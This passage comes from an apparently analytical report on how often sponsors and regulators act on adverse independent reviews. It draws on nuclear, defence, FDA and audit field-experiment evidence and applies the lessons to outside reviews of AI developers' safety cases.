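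The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an independent federal agency that can investigate and make recommendations but cannot fine a contractor or stop construction. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each of its formal recommendations, and most reviewers of AI cannot compel such a response. In January 2010 the board wrote to the Department of Energy about deficiencies in the department's requirements for mixing the waste and moving it through the plant (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2010). If solids settled, flammable hydrogen could build up in them, and enough plutonium might collect to start a chain reaction.

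In December 2010, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board unanimously approved a formal recommendation, *Pulse Jet Mixing at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2010). The energy secretary, Steven Chu, accepted it on 10 February 2011, but the board concluded that the wording of his reply effectively rejected two of its parts. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2011) told him so on 20 May and reaffirmed the whole recommendation. Chu gave a final acceptance a month later, according to a board chronology. In November, the Department of Energy (2011) published its plan for carrying out the recommendation.

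Anyone counting accepted recommendations would have wrongly recorded a success in February. The board avoided this because it had the right to respond to replies and written criteria for judging them. When an AI developer says it agrees with a reviewer, usually nobody is formally responsible for checking whether it has accepted every recommendation.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also investigated how managers treated people who raised concerns. Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer at one of the contractors, had questioned whether Bechtel had met a milestone that brought it a bonus of several million dollars. The milestone concerned the mixing problem. His lawyer said managers then moved him to a basement cubicle with no meaningful work, according to EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has ‘Atmosphere Adverse’ to Safety* (2011). The board made a second recommendation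 in its *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011). The mixing problem and the treatment of people who raised concerns were connected, because outside reviewers depend on insiders to tell them where to look.

In 2012 the department halted construction of the plant's pretreatment building, which was to house most of the doubtful mixers, and slowed work on another building. This is the largest change to follow a safety objection in any of these programmes. The board shares the credit with others, since Chu had brought in his own experts that year and a senior department engineer had also criticised Bechtel's design work. But the board had identified the mixing problem more than two years before the halt and had refused to let the department describe it as settled.

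The board closed its recommendation on mixing in January 2014. Schneider and Nartker (2014), in *DNFSB Closes Out Recommendation on Hanford Vit Plant Mixing Issue*, report that the board closed it because the department had changed its approach, and that the board warned that safety issues remained. Closing a recommendation, like accepting one, therefore does not prove that the problem has been solved. The department began turning radioactive waste into glass in October 2025, using a route that bypassed the pretreatment building. Congress kept funding the project throughout.

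### Weapons and spacecraft that cost too much

The US Army's Sergeant York was a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. Its sponsors claimed it would protect armoured units from low-flying aircraft and helicopters. Congress created an independent test office in the Pentagon in 1983, partly because it distrusted the armed services' own testing. The office reported to the defence secretary and to Congress. Field tests in 1985 showed that the gun added little to the protection from existing weapons, and Soviet helicopters could fire from beyond its range. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the gun that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

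Mars Sample Return was a plan by NASA and the European Space Agency to bring rocks collected by the Perseverance rover back to Earth. NASA claimed it could launch the main spacecraft in 2027 and 2028. In May 2023 it asked an independent board to examine the mission's technical plans, cost and schedule. The board, which could only advise, gave NASA 20 findings and 59 recommendations after a two-month evaluation.

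The *Mars Sample Return (MSR) Independent Review Board-2 Final Report* (2023) supported the mission's scientific goals but rejected the plan. David's *Mars Sample Return Project* reports that the board found a "near zero probability" of meeting the launch dates and blamed a budget and schedule that had been unrealistic from the beginning. SpacePolicyOnline's *Mars Sample Return Scientifically Critical, But Eye-Poppingly Expensive* reports that the board estimated the cost at $8 billion to $9.6 billion, with more than $1 billion a year needed for at least three years. The board also offered alternatives that would return the samples later and might cost more.

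NASA postponed the programme's next phase of development, according to SpaceNews. In 2024 it said that the likely cost and a return date of 2040 were unacceptable, and asked for cheaper designs. In January 2026 Congress declined to continue funding the existing programme. The board probably sped up this outcome by putting a credible price on the mission, but the American Institute of Physics notes that people had worried about the programme before the board existed. The board had wanted NASA to fix the mission, but its report could still have helped Congress to end it, since funders can use a review for a purpose the reviewers did not intend.

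Neither of these two programmes failed on safety, though they might suggest that a damning review can end a large project. The gun performed badly and Mars Sample Return cost too much. The mission did raise a safety question, how to keep any Martian organisms away from life on Earth, but Congress did not drop it for that reason.

The difference matters because of who bears the loss. If a gun does not work, the army that bought it suffers. If a spacecraft costs twice as much as planned, the agency and Congress have to find the money. But most of the harm from a reactor accident or an escaped virus would fall on people outside the programme. Evidence about cost also arrives early and is hard to dispute. The army could likewise see its gun miss, but the Atomic Energy Commission had no such direct evidence about a reactor accident that might never happen.

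Hanford risked both kinds of failure. Solids settling in a vessel could cause an explosion or clog a plant that cost billions of dollars. The department had to worry about both, so the halt in construction is weaker evidence than it might seem that safety findings change decisions. The same applies to OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Nimrod and the adviser who approved

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the defence ministry's independent adviser on the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod and did not object. BAE Systems wrote the first two parts of the safety case between 2001 and 2004, and the ministry's own project team completed the third by 2005. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the summary of the later inquiry, in which Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case the best opportunity to catch design flaws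 that had lain dormant for years.

The sponsors claimed that the Nimrod aircraft was acceptably safe. Bruxelles2 (2009) quotes Haddon-Cave's explanation that nearly everyone assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety work became a matter of filling in forms. He also found that BAE had deliberately kept from the ministry how many hazards it had left open, an omission that an independent adviser should catch.

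QinetiQ missed it because its staff had not read BAE's reports. The company sent someone poorly briefed to the meeting where the ministry considered the work, and later endorsed the safety case. In an extract from *The Nimrod Review* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Haddon-Cave assigns "substantial responsibility" for the safety case's failure to BAE and a share to QinetiQ.

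QinetiQ's approval was therefore no evidence that the aircraft was safe. The ministry would have been better off with no adviser, because it might then have read the reports more carefully itself. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the ministry should have treated this as a warning, but it kept the fleet in service, and XV230 caught fire less than two years later.

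Haddon-Cave's review had a large effect, but it came three years after 14 people died. In a statement (*Nimrod Review*, 2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent authority for the safety of military aircraft. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short, easy to understand and written in-house. As with Piper Alpha, it is hard to say how much of the reform was due to the review rather than the deaths that led to it.

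### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these programmes because they ended in an accident, a court case or a very large bill, so they are a biased sample of what follows an adverse review. There is usually no inquiry or book when a sponsor quietly fixes the fault, or ignores the reviewer and nothing goes wrong.

Suppose reviewers object to 100 projects. Sponsors heed the objections to 60 and ignore the objections to the other 40. Four of the 40 projects become famous because they have a serious accident, and two of the 60 because the sponsor cancelled something popular. A historian who studies only these six projects will conclude that sponsors ignore two-thirds of objections, when the true figure is 40%. The historian will also think that ignoring a reviewer always leads to a serious accident, although 36 of the 40 projects had none.

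The bias can also make reviewers look wiser than they were. Fermi 1 is famous because experts doubted the reactor and it later melted, even though they had changed their minds by then. Nobody would cite a reactor that the committee approved without reservations and that ran safely for 30 years. Nor would anyone cite a reactor that the committee delayed for no good reason, because nobody could show that it would have been safe without the delay.

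A researcher could get a fairer sample by starting from the reviews and then looking up what happened to each project. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has published notebooks of its letters on individual projects, including unremarkable ones, although the notebooks omit classified reports and possibly a few others. The researcher could match each letter to the licensing decision that followed. The Hanford board's recommendations and the department's replies are also public, but the researcher would have to read the replies as closely as the board did in 2011 to tell real acceptance from nominal acceptance.

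## How often decision-makers follow negative advice: counts from medicine and defence

Measuring how often decision-makers follow advice requires counting ordinary cases as well as famous ones. The best counts concern the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Before deciding, it can ask an advisory committee of mostly outside experts to vote on the company's evidence. The FDA nearly always approves a drug after a favourable vote, and it eventually approves about a third of the drugs its advisers vote against.

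An FDA advisory committee does much the same job as an independent reviewer of a safety case, and its advice is not binding either. But the FDA is judging someone else's product and loses no revenue by refusing it, so it probably finds negative advice easier to follow than an AI developer does.

### Votes on new drugs

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of them, the committee voted on whether the FDA should approve a new drug. Four votes were ties, and for the rest the researchers checked what the FDA had done one year after the vote and again on 30 November 2022.

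| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The right-hand column leaves out eight votes that a committee later repeated. In six of these, the committee first voted against the drug but supported it in the second vote, and the FDA then approved all six drugs. If these are included, the FDA eventually approved 26 of the 66 drugs (39%) that advisers had voted against.

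Among the drugs that the FDA approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a favourable committee vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New evidence may have emerged during the longer wait, so many of the late approvals may not have overruled the committee. But the FDA rarely called the advisers back to ask whether the new evidence satisfied them.

In some negative votes, the advisers asked only for a delay. They wanted the FDA to wait for trial results before approving the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both without waiting. They gave similar advice about a new use for a third cancer drug, pembrolizumab, and the FDA waited. All three are approvals after a negative vote, even though the FDA followed the advice on pembrolizumab.

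Approval counts also miss changes to the terms of approval. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval* examined dissent among FDA staff from 2011 to 2015 and found that in 11 of the 12 disputes over whether to approve a drug, the FDA approved it but required further study or a programme to manage its risks. This looks like the restricted release in the earlier worked example, where a doubtful review justified conditions more often than it justified refusal. The dissent may not have caused the conditions, though, since the FDA can also impose them on drugs that nobody disputes.

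### A strict agency or a lenient one

An earlier count seems to show the opposite pattern. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, across all the FDA's advisory committees, not only those on drugs. The FDA departed from its advisers' recommendation 22% of the time and was stricter than they were in three-quarters of those cases. In the later study, 20 of the 25 disagreements over new drugs were approvals against advice.

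Much of the difference comes from when the researchers stopped counting. Zhang and colleagues counted only what the FDA did within one year. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA initially did not approve 48 new products that advisers had supported, but later approved 29 of them. With a longer cutoff, those 29 cases count as agreements, and some negative votes that the FDA seemed to follow count as disagreements because it later approved the products.

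The deadline may matter even more for products already on sale, as most AI models are when a review appears. Zhang and colleagues counted 27 meetings about safety actions, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product. In 12 of these cases, the FDA did not take the recommended action within a year. Daval and colleagues, who mostly allowed much longer, found that the FDA had followed 23 of 26 votes on drug safety. The samples differ, but they suggest that the FDA often acts on safety advice slowly. Most of those 26 votes concerned the wording of a label, and only seven concerned withdrawing a drug.

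### Agreement without influence

Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%, across all types of decision. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Committees favoured 71% of the new drugs in the final count, and the FDA approved 78%. If votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 62% of the time.

Most of the remaining agreement could come from shared evidence. Advisers receive summaries of the company's data and copies of the FDA's review, so the two will often reach the same conclusion separately. Suppose the FDA's staff form a view on 100 drugs before the committees vote, and the votes match that view for 85. The advisers' influence can be seen only in the other 15. If the FDA changes its mind on three of those, agreement rises to 88%, but the advice has altered only three decisions.

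Daval and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA may be persuaded by its advisers, or the advisers may be good at predicting what it would do anyway. The FDA could also organise a committee in a way that favours the result it wants. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, note that committees include temporary voting members who join for particular meetings. Whoever picks those members has some room to influence the vote.

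The FDA eventually followed 97% of positive votes but only 67% of negative ones. From this gap, the health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter concludes that the agency "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs" (quoted in Craven, 2023, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). She considers this acceptable if it reflects the public's wish for fast access to treatments, and worrying if it reflects the industry's influence. But the gap could also arise without bias, because a company whose drug fails can run another trial and apply again, which can turn refusals into approvals but not the reverse. After one year, the FDA had followed 85% of positive votes and 88% of negative ones, which does not look like favouritism.

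The FDA can also avoid disagreement by asking for less advice. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. In February 2023 the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, said the purpose of a committee "is not to produce gladiator votes", according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. He wanted advice from outsiders but thought civil servants should decide on approval. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports a consultancy's finding that from 2017 to 2022 the FDA approved only six products against a committee's vote. That number could fall because fewer drugs were put to a vote, even if the FDA became less willing to follow committees' advice.

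### The approval of aducanumab

The best-known of these disagreements concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It removes amyloid plaque, a build-up in the brain associated with the disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an independent analysis indicated they were unlikely to succeed. The company then told the FDA that further analysis of the data might show a benefit.

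The FDA and Biogen spent the next year analysing the data together. According to the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in 12 months. They jointly wrote the briefing document for the advisory committee, although the FDA's statisticians had doubts about the data. The FDA later concluded that a joint document had been inappropriate given how much its offices disagreed.

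On 6 November 2020, none of the committee's 11 members recommended approval, even though the company had helped to write their briefing. In April 2021 an expert council inside the FDA also responded unfavourably to a normal approval. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, a faster route for serious diseases that allows approval based on an indirect sign of benefit. In this case the sign was a reduction in plaque, which the FDA judged reasonably likely to mean slower mental decline. The agency considered this route for about three weeks, never asked the committee about it, and approved the drug on 7 June.

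Three committee members resigned in protest. A month later the FDA narrowed the drug's label from everyone with Alzheimer's disease to people in the early stages, the group Biogen had studied. The company still had until August 2029 to complete a trial to confirm that the drug helped patients.

Aducanumab failed commercially long before that deadline. Biogen had estimated that sales could peak at $18 billion a year, but it earned $3 million from the drug in 2021. Several large hospitals, insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer it. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, mattered most, because Biogen expected it to cover more than 85% of the target patients. In April 2022 Medicare limited payment for the drug to patients in approved studies because there was "not currently enough evidence of demonstrating improved health outcomes", according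 to Healio's *Medicare will only cover Aduhelm for patients enrolled in clinical trials* (2022). The next month Biogen dismantled most of its sales operation for the drug.

Biogen abandoned aducanumab in January 2024 after failing to find a partner or outside financing. The company said the decision was unrelated to concerns about safety or effectiveness (Biogen, 2024).

A regulator approved aducanumab despite an adverse review, and Medicare then refused to pay for it. Medicare could see the same weak evidence as the advisers and would have had to decide about coverage anyway, so the advisers don't deserve all the credit for the refusal. Their vote and the resignations probably made it easier to defend. Medicare also had a reason to act that Anthropic's shareholders lack, because Biogen thought the drug could cost Medicare $12 billion in a single year.

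### Weapons that go into production

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, advises a similar decision-maker. By law, its director must report on whether a major weapon is effective and suitable for combat before the Pentagon decides on full-rate production, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A weapon is effective if it does its military job, and suitable if troops can operate and maintain it in the field.

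The law requires the Pentagon to have the report before deciding, but not to follow it. The director is only the defence secretary's "principal adviser". After a negative report, the secretary can cancel the weapon, as happened with the Sergeant York gun, order the services to fix it, or buy it as it is.

By then production has usually begun at a low rate. In an earlier report, GAO wrote that the services often did not run operational tests before production, partly because they had no finished examples to test. It accepted that some low-rate production had to start before testing was complete. DOT&E complained in its fiscal 2015 report that many weapons also enter the tests with serious problems that earlier testing had already revealed. The director therefore gives a verdict after the Pentagon has already paid for a production line.

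The most relevant number here is how many weapons the Pentagon bought in quantity after DOT&E had judged them ineffective or unsuitable. The office's activity summaries show that it prepared seven of the reports required before full-rate production in fiscal 2010 and 13 in fiscal 2011. These totals combine good and bad verdicts, so calculating a rate also requires the verdict in each report and the production decision that followed. Even if every report were negative, at an average of ten a year it would take six years to match the 60 negative votes in the FDA study.

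Counting production decisions would miss some of the office's influence. The office tested the Marine Corps' Enhanced Combat Helmet and found that the shell could bend inwards far enough to cause serious injury or death. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* reports that the Marines resisted the revised tests, which delayed the start of production. The helmet later passed and went into full production, so a count of final decisions would show only that the Marines bought it.

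GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found few significant disputes between DOT&E and the programmes it oversaw, perhaps because the office asks for reasonable tests or because one side tends to give way before a dispute becomes serious. DOT&E has power at this stage because it approves the services' test plans. In fiscal 2022 it approved 68 and rejected 3. An AI developer usually decides what an outsider may test, which gives it the advantage that Kamenica and Gentzkow describe. DOT&E's power over test plans takes much of that advantage away from the services, though they can still argue for buying the weapon.

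Agreement can also increase because the adviser's views move closer to the decision-maker's. In DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, the director writes of supporting the defence secretary's plan to change how the Pentagon buys weapons, and of helping the Pentagon deliver them faster. If the office's verdicts become milder as a result, the Pentagon will follow more of them without paying any more attention to testing.

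### What a 77% implementation rate measures

GAO tracks what happens to its own recommendations. By January 2026, federal agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO issued five years earlier, according to Legis1. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* covers a narrower group, the 2,148 items from its work on overlapping and duplicated programmes since 2011. Agencies and Congress had fully or partly addressed 1,662 of these (77%), and had fully addressed 72%.

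These rates are much higher than anything in the record of AI safety reviews, but in them a new form counts as much as a cancelled programme. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations ask for better records or clearer guidance, and agencies carry out 76 of them. The other 20 ask an agency to stop or delay something, and agencies carry out one. The overall rate is then 77%, but the rate for recommendations to stop or delay something is 5%.

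After the FDA approved aducanumab, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined 24 accelerated approvals in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* and had concerns about three. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. The inspector general made two recommendations. The FDA agreed to keep better records of its meetings with companies, and did. It rejected the proposal to define when its council on accelerated approval must advise on an application, and the inspector general closed that recommendation unimplemented in May 2026. The implementation rate is therefore 50%, but better record-keeping would not have prevented any of the three approvals.

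A five-year deadline is also far too long for AI. Developers replace their models within months, so a safeguard improved after five years would protect a model no longer in use.

### A comparable count for AI

The FDA studies work because the committees meet in public and vote before the FDA decides. A similar study of AI would need a full list of commissioned reviews, a record of each developer's plans before the review, and outcomes checked at fixed dates. It would also need to count each of the five grades of effect separately, because easy changes would dominate a combined total.

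The verdicts would also be hard to classify. METR found Anthropic's February argument about automated research inadequate but accepted its conclusion on other evidence, so people could reasonably disagree about whether that review was adverse or favourable. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that even a formal vote loses the advisers' hesitation, because it reduces a meeting to a single question. The fairest method would be to have several people classify each AI review without knowing what the developer did next.

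There are still too few reviews to count how often AI developers follow negative advice. At least two of the five detailed reviews described earlier were adverse, but all five came too late to show whether a developer would follow such advice before a release. Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4 came before the release, but it was based on tests of the model, not a safety case.

Even if both adverse reviews had arrived in time and the developers had ignored them, two cases would be too few to estimate how often developers ignore such reviews. A developer that follows 78% of adverse reviews would still ignore two in a row about one time in twenty. The FDA's 20 approvals after 60 negative votes provide much better evidence, but even they are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 23% to 46%. At two adverse reviews a year, it would take 30 years to collect 60 cases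 in AI.

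## What field experiments show about audits

When the FDA follows its advisers, nobody can be sure that it would have decided differently without them. A randomised trial can remove that kind of doubt about audits. Researchers randomly assign who is audited, or what kind of audit they get, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance is an effect of the audit. In two large trials, audits reduced pollution from factories in India and the amount of money missing from village road projects in Indonesia.

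No field experiment on audits of AI developers is publicly known. The closest evidence is a follow-up study of face-analysis software and the record of a New York City law on hiring software.

### Auditors that factories could not choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants leaving the plant in water and air, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in the credit-rating models. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably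 not taking all the measurements.

The researchers ran a two-year trial with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
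4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also checked some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% of them above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings from audits under the old system falsely showed compliance.

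The four changes cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of the total. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly on the plants that the researchers had assigned to them. The reform therefore changed how firms reported, not just which firms did the audits. For AI, this suggests that the terms a reviewer works under are a better reason to trust the review than the reviewer's reputation.

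### Cleaner factories where penalties were severe

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others. For a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be about a fifth of the average reading. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think those readings are genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

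The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had reduced their pollution the most, but many of their readings were still over the limits.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was more than ten times over. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from an honest audit. The trial did not vary the penalties, so this explanation rests on which plants improved. It does fit the earlier decision theory, in which a company responds to its own expected loss.

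The main obstacle to applying the result to AI is the lack of comparable enforcement. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. No authority has a similar record of punishing AI developers after adverse reviews. If reviewers became more honest and nothing else changed, their reports might improve while deployment decisions stayed the same.

### Four changes that came as a package

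Duflo and colleagues cannot say which change mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and some changes would probably fail alone. A flat fee would not stop plants from choosing lenient auditors if plants still made the choice. Auditors who were paid more but never checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

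Two comparisons give some evidence about the separate effects of the four changes, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors whose readings the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that the engineers might check those readings too. An AI developer that adopted only one of the four changes, such as paying reviewers a fixed fee, could not assume that it would get the trial's results.

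Repeating a random sample of tests should transfer best to AI. If a safety case relies on 50 test results and five are wrong, a second team that reruns ten of the tests at random has about a 69% chance of including at least one with a wrong result. The team could not check the safety case's reasoning in the same way, because no instrument measures whether a premise such as DeepMind's claim about stealth is true.

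Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had more than 30 audit firms for hundreds of plants. Only a few organisations can review a frontier safety case, and each may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. They also warn that the benefits might fade after the two years they studied, for example if the engineers who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

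### Village roads with a promised audit

The theory section suggested telling a developer in advance that outsiders will examine a random sample of its safety cases. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports a similar experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants, typically of about $8,800. After the grants were awarded but before construction began, 283 villages learned that government auditors would definitely inspect their project. In the other 325, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%. Olken randomised by subdistrict rather than by village, because officials might also behave better if they expected auditors in a neighbouring village.

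Once the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to estimate how much material the builders had used. They also surveyed local prices and asked villagers what they had earned. Olken compared the cost estimates with the villages' accounts and found that an average of 24% of the reported spending was missing. The promise of an audit cut this share by about eight percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 28% to just under 20%.

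Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so fear of public shame may explain much of the audits' effect. This is encouraging for AI, where publication is often the only sanction a reviewer has. However, an executive may fear a critical report less than a village official fears angry neighbours.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Olken thinks this may be because the auditors mostly found faults in procedure and rarely proof of theft. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about auditors of military safety cases. Officials who expected an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some may have replaced one kind of corruption with another. A developer could likewise respond to strict reviews of its public releases by taking more risks with internal deployment.

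### Asking the villagers to check

The same trial tested whether ordinary villagers could do the auditors' job. The programme paid each village in three instalments and released the second and third only after a village meeting approved the accounts. Usually 30 to 50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults attended, most of them from the village elite. In some villages, again chosen at random, Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations, which raised attendance by about 40%. In others they also distributed anonymous comment forms and had the results summarised at the meeting.

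Neither method significantly reduced the total amount of missing money. Olken reports that the invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of the spending. Workers had a strong reason to make sure they were paid, but nobody had much personal reason to measure the gravel, because the whole village shared the loss from a thin road.

Everyone would share the harm from a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, so few people have a personal reason to spend weeks checking its safety case when a developer asks for public comments. In this respect, a safety case is more like the gravel than the wages. The comment forms worked better where schools distributed them, because village officials could not steer the forms towards their own supporters. A developer that chooses who gets to comment could similarly favour its supporters.

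Paying grants in stages offers little protection if the people who approve each instalment are close to those who spend the money. Every village had to win approval at the meetings before it received the next instalment, yet about 28% of the money went missing in the villages without a promised audit.

Neither trial tested whether an audit can stop a project. Duflo and colleagues measured how much factories polluted while they operated, and Olken measured how villages spent grants they had already won. These outcomes correspond to an AI developer's documents and safeguards, not to decisions about deployment or funding. The researchers could also measure the harm directly within a couple of years. A trial of AI audits could not rely on counting catastrophes, because hopefully none would occur.

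### Face-analysis companies named in public

*Actionable Auditing*, an older study by Raji and Buolamwini, followed up a public audit called Gender Shades. The audit had found that programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people. Raji and Buolamwini reported that all three companies released updates within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, did worse in the follow-up, with error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

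This comparison was not a randomised trial, so the named companies may have differed from the others in ways that affected their progress, such as the size of their research teams or the timing of updates they had already planned. Five companies would be too few to average out such differences even with random assignment. Gender Shades had also not tested Amazon or Kairos, so the study shows that they were behind in the follow-up, but not how much they had improved.

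The audit probably caused some of the improvement, since three companies are unlikely to have reduced the same error within months of public criticism by coincidence. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Anyone with a suitable set of photographs could repeat the test, the result was a single embarrassing number, and companies could improve the product by fixing the fault without taking it off sale. The repairs that followed government tests of ChatGPT Agent had similar advantages, which adverse reviews of safety cases lack.

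### Employers who decide whether the law applies

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to pay for a yearly independent audit of racial and gender bias and to post the results. The law lets an employer keep using the software even if the audit finds severe bias, although the employer might then face a discrimination claim under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits of hiring software at 391 employers in autumn 2023. They searched as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants about the software. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to other parts of the job market.

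An employer without a posted audit has not necessarily broken the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer decides whether any of these is true. Two employers could use the same program and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

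A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer doesn't use such software, thinks the law doesn't apply, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to.

Bad results are the most likely to be withheld or removed. By a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a hiring process looks suspicious if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 80%. But in a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 80%,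 although the employer may have stopped using the software in New York.

Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense for an employer. The researchers put the maximum fine for breaking the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. If half of 100 tools were biased, and employers posted audits for 20 of the fair tools and one of the biased ones, readers would conclude from those 21 audits that about 95% of tools were fair.

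Even a posted audit may be incomplete. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules let auditors decide how they get access to the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Auditors may also omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason.

The law itself, rather than an adverse audit, changed at least one deployment decision. An employer told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York jobs, to comply with the law.

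### When the regulator cannot see either

The city's enforcement was weak too. The New York State comptroller's auditors reviewed it for July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that they looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's agency had found one. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

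This is close to the second opinion proposed in the theory section as a way to tell good behaviour from weak reviewing. The city's single finding could have meant that employers were obeying the law, but the state's 17 suggest that the city was missing violations, although nobody had proved them. According to the comptroller's announcement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. These omissions had hidden possible violations from the regulator as well as from job applicants.

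DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency promised to adopt most of the state's recommendations. Someone still has to check whether the agency does so, as at Hanford.

New York's experience probably applies to AI developers more directly than either randomised trial does, because Anthropic, like New York's employers, decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold at which its policy can require a full outside review. Regulators could list the few companies that build frontier models more easily than every employer that uses hiring software, but they could still miss internal models and unpublished reviews.

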